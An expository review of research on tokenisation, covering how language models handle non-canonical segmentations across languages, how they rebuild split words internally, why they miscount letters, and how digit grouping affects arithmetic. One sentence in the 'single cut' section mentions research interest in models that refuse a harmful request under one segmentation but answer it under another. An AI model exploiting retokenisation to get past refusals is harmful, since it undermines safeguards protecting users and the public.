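Kudo's Unigram tokeniser can find the best segmentation quickly because it treats the pieces as independent. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model, because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Geh and colleagues prove that finding the most likely segmentation is NP-complete and that summing the probabilities of all segmentations is at least as hard (#P-hard). No known method can do either exactly for every long text in a reasonable time.

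Most researchers use the probability of the canonical segmentation as the probability of the text. Geh and colleagues checked this on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M by estimating the sum over all segmentations from random samples. The estimate was not meaningfully higher than the canonical probability in any of their cases. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting canonical tokens, so the model learns to give other segmentations little probability.

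They then used the estimated sums to choose between answers to multiple-choice questions. After they tuned the number of samples, accuracy rose in eight of nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points per model. This is weak evidence that the alternatives contain useful information. Each test had 1,000 questions, and the largest gain took Mamba from 16.6% to 22.3% on a test where random guessing would score 25%.

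### Twenty tests in English

Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models can mostly handle unfamiliar segmentations, even though they have seen most words segmented in only one way. They gave three models the questions from 20 standard tests in three forms: with canonical tokens, with a random finer segmentation, and with every character as its own token. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

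| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen solved 87.3% of a set of school arithmetic problems with the text cut normally, 81.2% with random cuts and 78.8% with single letters. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 73.9% to 50.8% with random cuts and 38.1% with single letters. The three models in the table rank in the same order by normal accuracy as by how well they cope with different cuts, so stronger models seem to cope better. In Chinese, cutting everything into single characters lowered Qwen's scores on two tests by only 2.0 and 3.6 points.

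The percentages in the table somewhat overstate how robust the models are, because 11 of the 20 tests are multiple choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. On MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 44.2% when the text was split into single characters, so it kept 65% of its score. But guessing gives 25%, and Llama kept only 44% of its lead over guessing.

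Models generally perform worse when the same text is cut into more tokens. To vary the number of tokens, Zheng and colleagues made the tokeniser skip each BPE merge with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Performance fell as the token sequence grew longer relative to the canonical one, and the trend was statistically significant across tasks.

On a few tasks, an alternative segmentation worked better than the canonical one. The researchers looked for such cases with Llama 3.1 8B. For the first three tasks below, they split the text into single characters. For sums with ten-digit numbers, they grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

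| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The model received no extra training for these tasks, so it already had some ability that it did not show with the canonical segmentation. But the researchers designed the tasks to favour the alternative segmentation, and separating the letters evidently does not help with every task that involves them. On CUTE, an existing test of manipulating letters, words and sentences, the same model's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when it received the text as single characters.

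### Why base models fail

Base models write nonsense when a prompt is split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning, and counted how many words in each answer were among the 10,000 most common English words. For the base models, the share was at most 32%. In one prompt, the writer mentioned liking having guests and asked for a recipe. The base model's continuation stayed on the subject of enjoying guests at home, but with misspellings such as "haviin" and "hoome".

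Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning. To find out which part mattered, the researchers repeated this stage on a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, changing one thing at a time. With normal instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its answers to single-character prompts were common English words. The result held when the training penalty also covered the request, and when the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" replaced the usual markers between turns. The share fell to 7% without any markers, and to 18% when the markers were kept but the request and response were replaced with two halves of one response. The model needs to learn that the prompt and the answer are separate turns, and where one ends and the other begins.

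Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and instruction-tuned models both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently no matter how badly the request is written.

Two small tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. When asked to repeat a word split into single letters, the base model was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both could usually identify the word. In the other test, the models had to pick the misspelt word from a pair: a correctly spelt word split into single letters and a real misspelling in canonical tokens. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%. This result is less conclusive, because a model that could not do the task at all would also score about 50%.

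### Twenty-seven languages

English is a favourable case because most common English words are single tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar experiment in July 2026 with six tests in 27 languages. They drew at random from all segmentations, including those that remove a canonical cut. The table shows the average drop in score, relative to the score with canonical tokens.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
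|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drop with random segmentation is about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured in English, although the tests and the random segmentations were different. Qwen's accuracy in English stayed close to normal at every degree of fragmentation, but it fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

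Alternative segmentations are usually longer, so length alone might have caused the drop. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a science test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell in 23 of 24 languages, by 2.8 points on average. Hungarian fell from 78.9% to 71.1% and Arabic from 78.3% to 73.0%, while English and Chinese hardly changed. Length cannot explain those losses, though it may well contribute when the text is cut into smaller pieces.

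Ghosh and Jyothi also report that models cope less well with re-cutting when the canonical segmentation is already fragmented. They analysed individual questions from the science test in four languages, controlling for whether the model had answered the canonical version correctly. In English, the odds of a correct answer after re-cutting were about a third as high for each additional token per word. The effect was nearly as strong in Chinese, but in Basque and Italian the odds fell by only about 13%. The analysis covers only four languages, and fragmented text is often in languages with less training data. Ghosh and Jyothi say they have not separated the effect of fragmentation from that of limited training data.

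The relationship has to break down at the extreme. Qwen's tokeniser already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, which leaves about 13 possible segmentations for an average test sentence, while Gemma's allows about 10^60. Splitting the science test into single characters therefore changed little for Qwen, whose accuracy in Gujarati fell from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%.

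The two studies found opposite results on whether multiple-choice or short-answer tests are affected more. In English, all three models kept more of their performance when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because the model's own answer is in canonical tokens, which gives it normal text to continue from. In the multilingual study, all three models lost more performance on short answers. One of its two short-answer tests requires the model to copy a phrase from a passage, which may be harder when the passage is split into unfamiliar tokens.

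Larger models again did better. Across three sizes of Qwen 3, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the drop shrank from 21.1% to 16.2% on multilingual arithmetic problems and from 14.6% to 10.8% on questions about a passage.

### How a model puts the word back together

Ordinary text is full of names, rare words and endings that take several tokens, so training gives models many chances to learn to assemble words from pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens inside a model to words split into several tokens. According to the summary in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026), attention in the first few layers gathers the pieces at the position of the last one. Another part of the layers, which works on each position separately, then turns the mixture into a hidden state close to the embedding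 the word would have had as a single token. Later layers can use this word-like state regardless of how the word was split.

A model that has learned to assemble "tik" and "token" in this way might also be able to assemble "l", "o" and "w". *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this on instruction-tuned models given questions letter by letter.

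They first looked for the missing words in the hidden states. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at every letter with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and noted the five best matches. If " gas" was among them at any position, they counted " gas" as recovered, though the model had received only the letters. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51.1% and 96.8% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and the test. Because a match at an unrelated position could count by accident, the researchers also tried accepting only matches at the word's own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

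A recovered word might still be a by-product that the model never uses. In the second experiment, Yang and colleagues removed it. Each token t has a direction w in the space of hidden states, taken from the table that produces the model's output scores. At the letters of that token, they changed the hidden state h to

h − (h · w) w

where h · w measures how far h points along w. If w has length 1, nothing of that direction remains, and everything at right angles to it stays as it was. When the removal began in the early layers, accuracy dropped substantially. When it began later, accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the model had already used the word. In Llama 3.2 3B, the early layers recovered only about a quarter of the words, yet removing those did most of the damage.

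The third experiment blocked attention among the letters of the same word so that they could not combine. This greatly reduced accuracy when the block started in the early layers, but had much less effect when it covered only later layers. Blocking attention in just the first five layers also lowered the share of words recovered in every model and test.

When "What is the capital of France?" was split into single letters, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Blocking attention among the letters of "France" only reduced this to 18%, followed by "Rome" with 17% and "Berlin" with 12%. These are all capitals, so the block did not simply break the model. It still treated the question as one about a capital, but could not reliably identify the country.

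Together, the experiments give good evidence that these models rebuild words early and depend on the result. The experiments don't explain why some models perform so much better than others when the text is cut differently. The table shows the results for an easy science test.

| Model | Canonical accuracy | Accuracy with single letters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
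| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. It may store the words in a form that a comparison with embeddings cannot detect. Its recovery score was 86% for tokens with two characters and 39% for those with five or more.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, size and early recovery went together with robustness. Splitting text into single letters lowered the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter version by as much as 24.5 points, the 3-billion version by 6.7 and the 7-billion version by 2.3. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, had a recovery curve much like that of the 7-billion Qwen, but its score fell by 58.4 points, to the level of guessing.

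### The differences that remain

If a model rebuilt every word perfectly, it would give the same answer however a prompt was segmented. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo 2 7B through pretraining to see how close it comes to this. They compared the hidden state at the end of a programming problem in canonical tokens with those for re-cut versions of the same problem. During training, the differences shrank in the early and middle layers but did not disappear. In the last layer, the average difference grew. That layer's output differs from the one before only by a rescaling step, so part of the growth may be a change of scale.

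The model also learned to recognise a re-cut passage as the same text. Jain and colleagues measured the model's average prediction error on Wikipedia passages, in units called nats. Without context, the error was about 2.5 nats per token, or a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. When a re-cut copy of the passage came first, with a note that the two texts were identical, the error fell to 0.06 nats, or a probability of 94%. The benefit of the re-cut copy grew steadily over pretraining, so the ability to read alternative segmentations does not depend on instruction tuning.

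The remaining differences can be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Jain and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B many segmentations of each of 164 programming problems from the HumanEval test. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the segmentation could vary the result. If c of n segmentations lead to a correct program, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

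pass(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success among 151 segmentations, ten attempts have a chance of 10 in 151, or 6.6%.

The success rate rose with the number of attempts, and the model solved some problems only from re-cut prompts. Ordinary random sampling from the canonical prompt solved more problems overall. Its lead was clearer when both methods used the same number of prompt tokens, because re-cut prompts contain more tokens. Prompts with added typing errors also did better than re-cut ones, although the two kinds of change may differ in strength.

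Successful segmentations were sometimes similar to one another. For one problem, 13 of 256 random segmentations led to a correct program. The researchers then joined neighbouring tokens one pair at a time, kept each join that still led to a correct program, and found another 374 successful segmentations. The same procedure found new successful segmentations for only two of four other problems.

### The effect of a single cut

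Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of the smallest possible change in tokenisation, splitting one token in two. They took twenty sentences in canonical tokens, tried each of the 526 splits the vocabulary allowed, and recorded how the penalty for a fixed continuation changed in the base model OLMo 2 7B. The median split raised the penalty by 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less probable, but 39.2% of the splits made it more probable.

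A few splits had much larger effects. The largest came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence that begins "The river had carved a deep canyon over". This raised the penalty by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that raised the penalty, the largest tenth of increases accounted for a third of the total rise.

The properties of a split hardly predict its effect. Wolf and colleagues tested seven, including how rare the token is, how long it is and where the cut falls. The identity of the sentence explained 18% of the variation in the effect, and adding all seven properties raised this to only 21%. The median effect was similar in Wikipedia text, at 0.13 nats, and larger in computer code, at 0.29 nats.

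To see how cuts add up, the researchers split tokens in 16 sentences one at a time, up to twenty times, following 50 random paths per sentence. The average penalty rose in every sentence. Each further cut added more to it than the last in nine sentences and less in four, while the other three showed no clear trend. A rise common to all sentences accounted for 36% of the variation in the penalty change, differences between sentences for 43%, and the choice of tokens to split for 21%. An average result for "random segmentation" can therefore hide large differences between prompts.

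Instruction tuning changes which cuts matter. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurements on tuned models, OLMo 2 and a tuned version of Llama 3.1 kept 30 to 44% of the base model's pattern of sensitive positions, while OLMo 3 kept only about 10%. Wolf and colleagues are mainly interested in a more serious inconsistency, in which a model refuses a harmful request when it is split one way and answers it when it is split another.

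### Alternative segmentations that models write

A model can write any token in the vocabulary at each step, and nothing checks whether the tokeniser would have cut the finished text the same way. After "low", the model could write "es" and "t" instead of "est". The reader would see "lowest" either way, but the model's next token depends on which tokens it wrote before.

Pretraining makes the canonical segmentation much more likely in most cases, but not all. In an example from Geh and colleagues, Gemma's tokeniser cuts " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess". The model gives that segmentation 47% of the word's total probability and gives 52% to " tongue" and "less", the split that a person would choose. For the odd word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical segmentation gets 0.04%, and "Hyp", "no", "patu" and "rist" get 99.5%.

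The longer a model writes, the more likely it is to leave the canonical segmentation at some point. If the chance is p for each token and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one departure in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on canonical text and found that it departed from canonical tokenisation at a rate of 0.01% per token. At that rate, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% in 1,000 tokens and 63% in 10,000. Geh and colleagues also found that when models write without a prompt, longer texts are less likely to be fully canonical. Most of the departures were in non-English text, much of it computer code.

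The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted online, reports preliminary experiments in which each non-canonical token multiplied the odds that the next word would also be non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. For OLMo 7B, the factor was 2.6 within the next two words and still 1.35 after thirty to sixty words. When half the words in a prompt were split into non-canonical tokens, models wrote non-canonical tokens 8 to 17 times as often as they did after the same prompt in canonical tokens. Base models similarly pick up apparent misspellings from their prompts, but here the text can still look normal.

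Training can also teach a model to write non-canonical tokens. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on responses they had split into tokens at random, and at one strong setting 92% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical. They show mathematically that this happens because the training penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture of segmentations in the responses. Re-splitting only the prompts does not have this effect, because the model still learns to predict canonical tokens.

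## Letters and digits inside a token

Models can usually read a word split into unusual pieces, but they are notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of 2024 got letter counts wrong about half the time. The common explanation is that a model can't see letters. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers. The post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* agrees and adds that ChatGPT has trouble reversing tokens such as "riedenheit", which would be trivial for a model that worked letter by letter.

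The explanation is right about the input, but it doesn't follow that the model lacks the facts it needs. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that a word's letter count is the sum of its tokens' counts:

count(r, strawberry) = count(r, str) + count(r, aw) + count(r, berry) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

A model could therefore store, for every token, how often each letter occurs in it. For 26 letters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that comes to 2.6 million small numbers, which is little for a model with billions of parameters. The model would not need to know the order of the letters. Boman proves that this solution exists but not that training produces it, and reports no experiments.

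A language model can miscount the letters in a word for several reasons. It may never have learned how a token is spelled, or it may have learned the spelling but fail to use it when it answers. It may also use the right spelling but make a mistake while counting the letters.

### Spelling in the embeddings

Models do learn a good deal about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that learn to read one property from a model's internal numbers. They trained one probe per letter to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the tokens contained the letter. Forms of the same word never appeared in both the training and the test set, so a probe could not get "cats" right just by having seen "cat".

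The results in the table are F1 scores, which balance missed letters against false alarms. Guessing scores about 50. GPT-J is an open model from 2021, and GloVe is an older set of word embeddings that does not come from a transformer.

| Embeddings | F1 score | Score with random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (with capitals) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe (300 numbers per word) | 67.6 | 49.6 |

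The method also worked for other scripts in a multilingual model, with scores from 76.4 for Arabic to 81.4 for Cyrillic.

It is less clear how the spelling gets into the embeddings. Grammar accounts for some of it. Only about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can guess the y. Probes given only grammatical features beat chance, but grammar could not explain all the spelling information in the embeddings. Alphabetical word lists might teach a model the first letter of each word, but the GPT-J probes identified second letters almost as often as first letters (94.5% and 95.2%), so such lists can't be the main source.

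Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that variation in tokenisation also helps models learn which letters a token contains. Rabe counts 22 different tokens that GPT-4's tokeniser uses to write "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. A model that learns that all these token sequences stand for one word gets some indirect evidence about their letters.

These probes tested whether a letter occurs in a token, not how often, so they could detect that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two.

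### Counting in a single step

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested letter counting directly. They gave models 10,000 unfinished statements, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the most probable next token as the answer, so a model could not spell out the word first. Guessing would score 33%, because the correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3.

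The twelve models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The base models scored close to 33% and the instruction-tuned ones around 40%. The models were hardly counting. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama base models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three numbers. After instruction tuning, most models alternated between "1" and "2".

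Yet probes could recover the correct count from the same models. Datta and colleagues trained a simple linear probe for each letter and layer, with about 1,000 words for each possible count, and tested it only on words it had not seen. For a letter whose counts run from 0 to 3, guessing would score 25%. The results for Qwen 2.5 3B depended on the position of the hidden state:

| Position | Probe accuracy |
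|---|---|
| A single token (count within that token) | above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word (count for the whole word) | above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | below 80% in every layer |

The model computes its answer at the last token of the prompt, where some of the information has already been lost. Datta and colleagues call this loss moderate. The correct count was also readable in cases where the model answered incorrectly.

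They conclude that models often compute the right answer internally and then fail to express it. The probes support only the weaker claim that information about the letters is available inside the model. A probe learns from thousands of words labelled with the right count, so it may combine scattered letter information into a count that the model itself never forms.

To find out where the answers go wrong, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and converts it into token probabilities as if it came from the last one. At each stage they calculated the gap

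Δp = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct answer)

If the model gives "1" a probability of 60% and the correct "3" a probability of 25%, the gap is 35 percentage points. The table shows how much three late parts of the model widened this gap on average, in percentage points. The feed-forward part of a layer works on each position separately.

| Part of the model | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
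|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part, second-to-last layer | 4 | almost none |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward part, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues describe this as late suppression of the correct answer, in which the last layers override the letter information with a simple default, such as always answering "1".

However, the averages come from about 100 questions that each model got wrong, which partly guarantees the result. A wrong answer must end up more probable than the right one, and neither number is likely to have much probability in the early layers, so the gap has to grow at some later layer.

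Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers ran a model on two prompts with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada", and copied parts of its internal state from the first run into the second. If a part carries useful information, copying it should move the answer towards the first count. No single attention head (one of the parallel attention units in each layer) carried the letter information, and effects of less than 5% were scattered over many layers. But one head in the last layer of Qwen 2.5 3B consistently moved the answer the wrong way, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. This is better evidence that a late component works against the correct answer, though the effect is too small to explain a complete failure to count. A more direct test would switch off the late components and check whether accuracy improves.

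Accuracy was also lower for words with more tokens, but this is weak evidence that splitting a word into more tokens causes errors. Words with more tokens tend to be longer and contain more repeated letters, and a model that nearly always answers "1" will usually be wrong when the letter is repeated.

The larger models in the study failed in the same way as the smaller ones, which Datta and colleagues take as a sign that scale does not help. The largest model they tested has 9 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024, so the result can't be extended to the much larger models of 2026.

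### Adding the spelling to the embedding

If missing information were the whole problem, a model that receives the spelling of each token should count well. Rabe and two co-authors built such a model. Its embedding for a token t is the average of an ordinary embedding and one made from the token's bytes:

e(t) = ½ · (e_token(t) + e_spelling(t))

e_spelling(t) = (1/α) · Σ Rᵢ bᵢ

Here bᵢ is a learned embedding for the token's i-th byte, up to the sixteenth. Rᵢ rotates that embedding by an amount that depends on i, so "was" and "saw" get different sums. α keeps the two halves of the average at a similar size. The two r's in "berry" each add a term, so the token's embedding contains something close to a count of its letters.

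The researchers trained two models of 918 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with these embeddings and one without. The tests used words of 4 to 10 letters, and every prompt included three worked examples.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | 0% | 0% |

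Adding the spelling more than doubled the score for counting, so part of the difficulty comes from missing information. But even with the letters, the better model had not learned to count reliably and got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong.

Reversing did not improve. Both models scored zero, writing the word forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe's explanation is that reversal needs a procedure that handles the letters in sequence, which better embeddings don't provide. The reversal test had only 100 words, against 2,450 for each of the others, but the result is still clear enough.

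The new embeddings also helped with ordinary text. The average prediction penalty fell from 2.912 to 2.897, about as much as 8% more computation would achieve. Most of this gain did not depend on the spellings being correct. When the researchers gave each token the spelling of a random other token, the penalty still fell to 2.901.

### Writing the letters out

A model that writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" before it answers turns one hard step into many easy ones. As Boman points out, each letter it writes becomes a token that later steps can use. The model must still have learned the spelling, but it only has to produce one letter at a time, and it can then attend to each letter at a separate position.

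Separating the letters in a prompt also helps models count them. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tested this with strings of letters on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Spaces or commas between the letters improved performance by 13 to 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps failing at basic math because of tokenization*. When the tokeniser joined neighbouring letters into one token, the models did worse with written reasoning than without it.

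Models can miscount letters even when each letter is its own token. Llama 3.1 8B got more than a quarter of its letter counts wrong when Zheng and colleagues gave it every character as a separate token. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words. They found that errors depended on the number of letters in a word and, above all, on how many letters occurred more than once, but not on how common the word or its tokens were. If models miscounted mainly because they did not know the spellings, rare tokens should have caused more errors than common ones.

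A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. In *How many r's in Strawberry?*, an informal poll by the AI company Opper, Meta's Llama 4 Scout correctly spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then counted two r's. Opper reports that in another of its polls, GPT-5.2 reached three in its reasoning but then voted for a different number.

### Letter tasks in recent models

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent controlled comparison. It gave eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters several tasks on single words, some with written reasoning ("thinking") and some without. One task was to give the length of a word, which is again the sum of the lengths of its tokens.

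Some of these models are far better at such tasks than the ones Datta and colleagues studied. With four worked examples in the prompt, most of the models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more on the four easiest tasks, which were giving a word's length, checking whether it contains a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. In the Qwen 3.5 family, accuracy on word length rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Giving a word's length is a different task from counting one letter, but the results show why a failure in small models is a poor guide to how larger ones will perform.

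Accuracy on word length fell as the number of tokens rose. These figures are for English words, with no worked examples:

| Tokens in the word | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 100% |
| 6 or more | 46.2% | 75% |

The two columns come from partly different models, so the difference between them isn't entirely due to reasoning. Words with more tokens are also usually longer, so their letters are harder to count however the tokeniser splits the words.

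Many of the wrong counts were off by one. Gemma 4 31B gave "undeclared" 11 letters instead of 10, although the word's tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared", have 4, 2 and 4 letters. It also gave "verisimilarly" ("ver", "isim", "ilarly") 14 letters instead of 13.

Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenisers have few long tokens that match random strings, so each token covered 1.9 characters on average, compared with 3.2 in English words. Only 25 of 197 comparisons across all tasks showed a significant difference, but random strings were easier in 23 of those, presumably because each token contains fewer letters.

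Written reasoning did not always help. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without it on the four easiest tasks. Qwen 3.6 27B recognised palindromes better with reasoning when the prompt had no examples (95.5% against 91.9%), but worse when it had four (88.6% against 95.2%). With four examples, reasoning led the model to reject more genuine palindromes.

Tasks that need a long procedure remained hard. In one, the models had to find the edit distance between two words, which is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B got 89% right, and no other model got more than 43%. In the hardest task, the models had to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best score was 6.75%. Even a model that knows every token's length would have to add up hundreds of lengths without error.

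There is much less evidence about the leading commercial models. *CharBench* (2025) gave commercial and open models questions about counting letters and finding their positions, and their average accuracy was 50.3%. That was in August 2025. Since then, most public reports have been single answers to the strawberry question or a variant of it:

- In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answered the standard question correctly, but Rabe easily found variants that led to errors, such as a misspelt "strawberry" with an extra r.
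- In December 2025, GPT-5.2 still counted two r's, while Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen counted three, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025).
- On April 28, 2026, the ChatGPT account on X announced that the chatbot could now pass the test. Users promptly got it to fail on "cranberry", as TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reports.
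- In June 2026, Google's AI Overview was still finding p's in "Google", according to Yank-Jacobs.
- Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered "three" in Opper's *How many r are in strawberry*. Claude Fable 5 spelled out the word first.

The standard question is now a poor test because it is so famous. Rabe also presents evidence that developers have explicitly trained recent models on it. The "cranberry" errors are consistent with this, since a model that had learned a general way to count would handle both words.

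These reports show that commercial models could still make such mistakes in the first half of 2026, but not how often. They are also weak evidence of what the models can do without written reasoning, because a chatbot may reason or run a program before it shows an answer. The largest models may or may not share the one-step failures of small models.

### Sounds and syllables

Tokenisation also obscures how a word sounds. English spelling is a rough guide to pronunciation, so a model with little information about spelling should also have trouble with rhymes and syllables. Liao and Shi (2026) tested this in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, using probes on six models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B.

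The rhyme test used 200 rhyming pairs with different last letters, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that do not rhyme. At the best layer, the probe was right 79.8% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 66.2% for GPT-2, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers put slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y", accuracy rose to 85.1% for Llama and 79.1% for GPT-2. A version of the byte-level model ByT5 with only 300 million parameters reached 80.1%.

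The slashes made rhymes easier to read from the hidden states but did not reliably improve the models' answers about rhymes. As with letter counts, a model can contain information that its answers do not reflect.

For syllables, Liao and Shi measured how far a tokeniser's cuts differ from the syllable boundaries:

distance = positions where the two disagree / all positions where a cut is possible

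The word "musical" can be cut at six positions. Its syllables are mu·si·cal, with cuts after the second and fourth letters. A tokeniser that produces "mus" and "ical" cuts after the third. The two divisions differ at three of the six positions, so the distance between them is 0.5.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted the number of syllables better for matching words, which have a distance of zero, than for words with a distance above 0.25. At the best layer, R², the share of the variation that a probe can predict, was 0.94 for the matching words and 0.79 for the others, where 1 is perfect.

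This difference probably exaggerates the effect on knowledge of sound. When tokens match syllables, the probe can find the number of syllables by counting tokens. BERT scored 0.999 on the matching words at the embedding stage, before any layer had processed them, which suggests that the probe was counting tokens. A probe can't predict pronunciation that way, and on that task the difference for Llama was much smaller, 0.39 against 0.35.

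Liao and Shi also showed that further training can improve a model's answers without a new tokeniser. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 examples that spelled out pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The model improved at judging rhymes, counting syllables and transcribing words. Its scores fell slightly on school arithmetic, from 69.9% to 68.8%, and on general exam questions, from 65.3% to 64.4%.

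### Digits in groups of three

Poor splitting causes more trouble for numbers than for words, because a digit's value depends on its place. GPT-3's tokeniser made numbers especially hard to handle, since the number of digits in a token followed no useful pattern. "2020" was a single token, number 41655, but "2021" was two, "20" and "21". *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* explains that to work out 2020 + 1, the model had to learn that token 41655 plus token 16 gives tokens 1238 and 2481.

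Later tokenisers are more regular and use either single digits or groups of up to three. Meta moved from single digits in its early Llama models to groups in newer ones, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). With groups of three, it matters which end the tokeniser starts from. Here is one sum, 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395, cut both ways:

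| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 · 207 · 991 · 3 | 8 · 492 · 079 · 913 |
| Second number | 487 · 727 · 848 · 2 | 4 · 877 · 278 · 482 |
| Sum | 133 · 693 · 583 · 95 | 13 · 369 · 358 · 395 |

From the right, each group of the sum comes from the two groups above it and a possible carry:

- 913 + 482 = 1395, so write 395 and carry 1.
- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358.
- 492 + 877 = 1369, so write 369 and carry 1.
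- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

When digits are grouped from the left, the groups in the sum do not line up with those in the numbers being added. The 849 in the first number stands for 849 × 10⁷, but the 133 in the sum stands for 133 × 10⁸. Adding the first groups gives 849 + 487 = 1336, which is one digit too long for a token. The first token of the sum is therefore 133, and the 6 goes into the next token. The second groups, with a carry, give 207 + 727 + 1 = 935. The 9 and 3 complete the token 693, and the 5 goes into the token after that. Every later token of the sum also mixes digits from two columns of groups.

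If the sum had only ten digits, the groups would line up from the left too. Grouping from the left misaligns them when the sum is longer than the numbers being added, or when those numbers differ in length. The sum of two random ten-digit numbers has eleven digits about 60% of the time.

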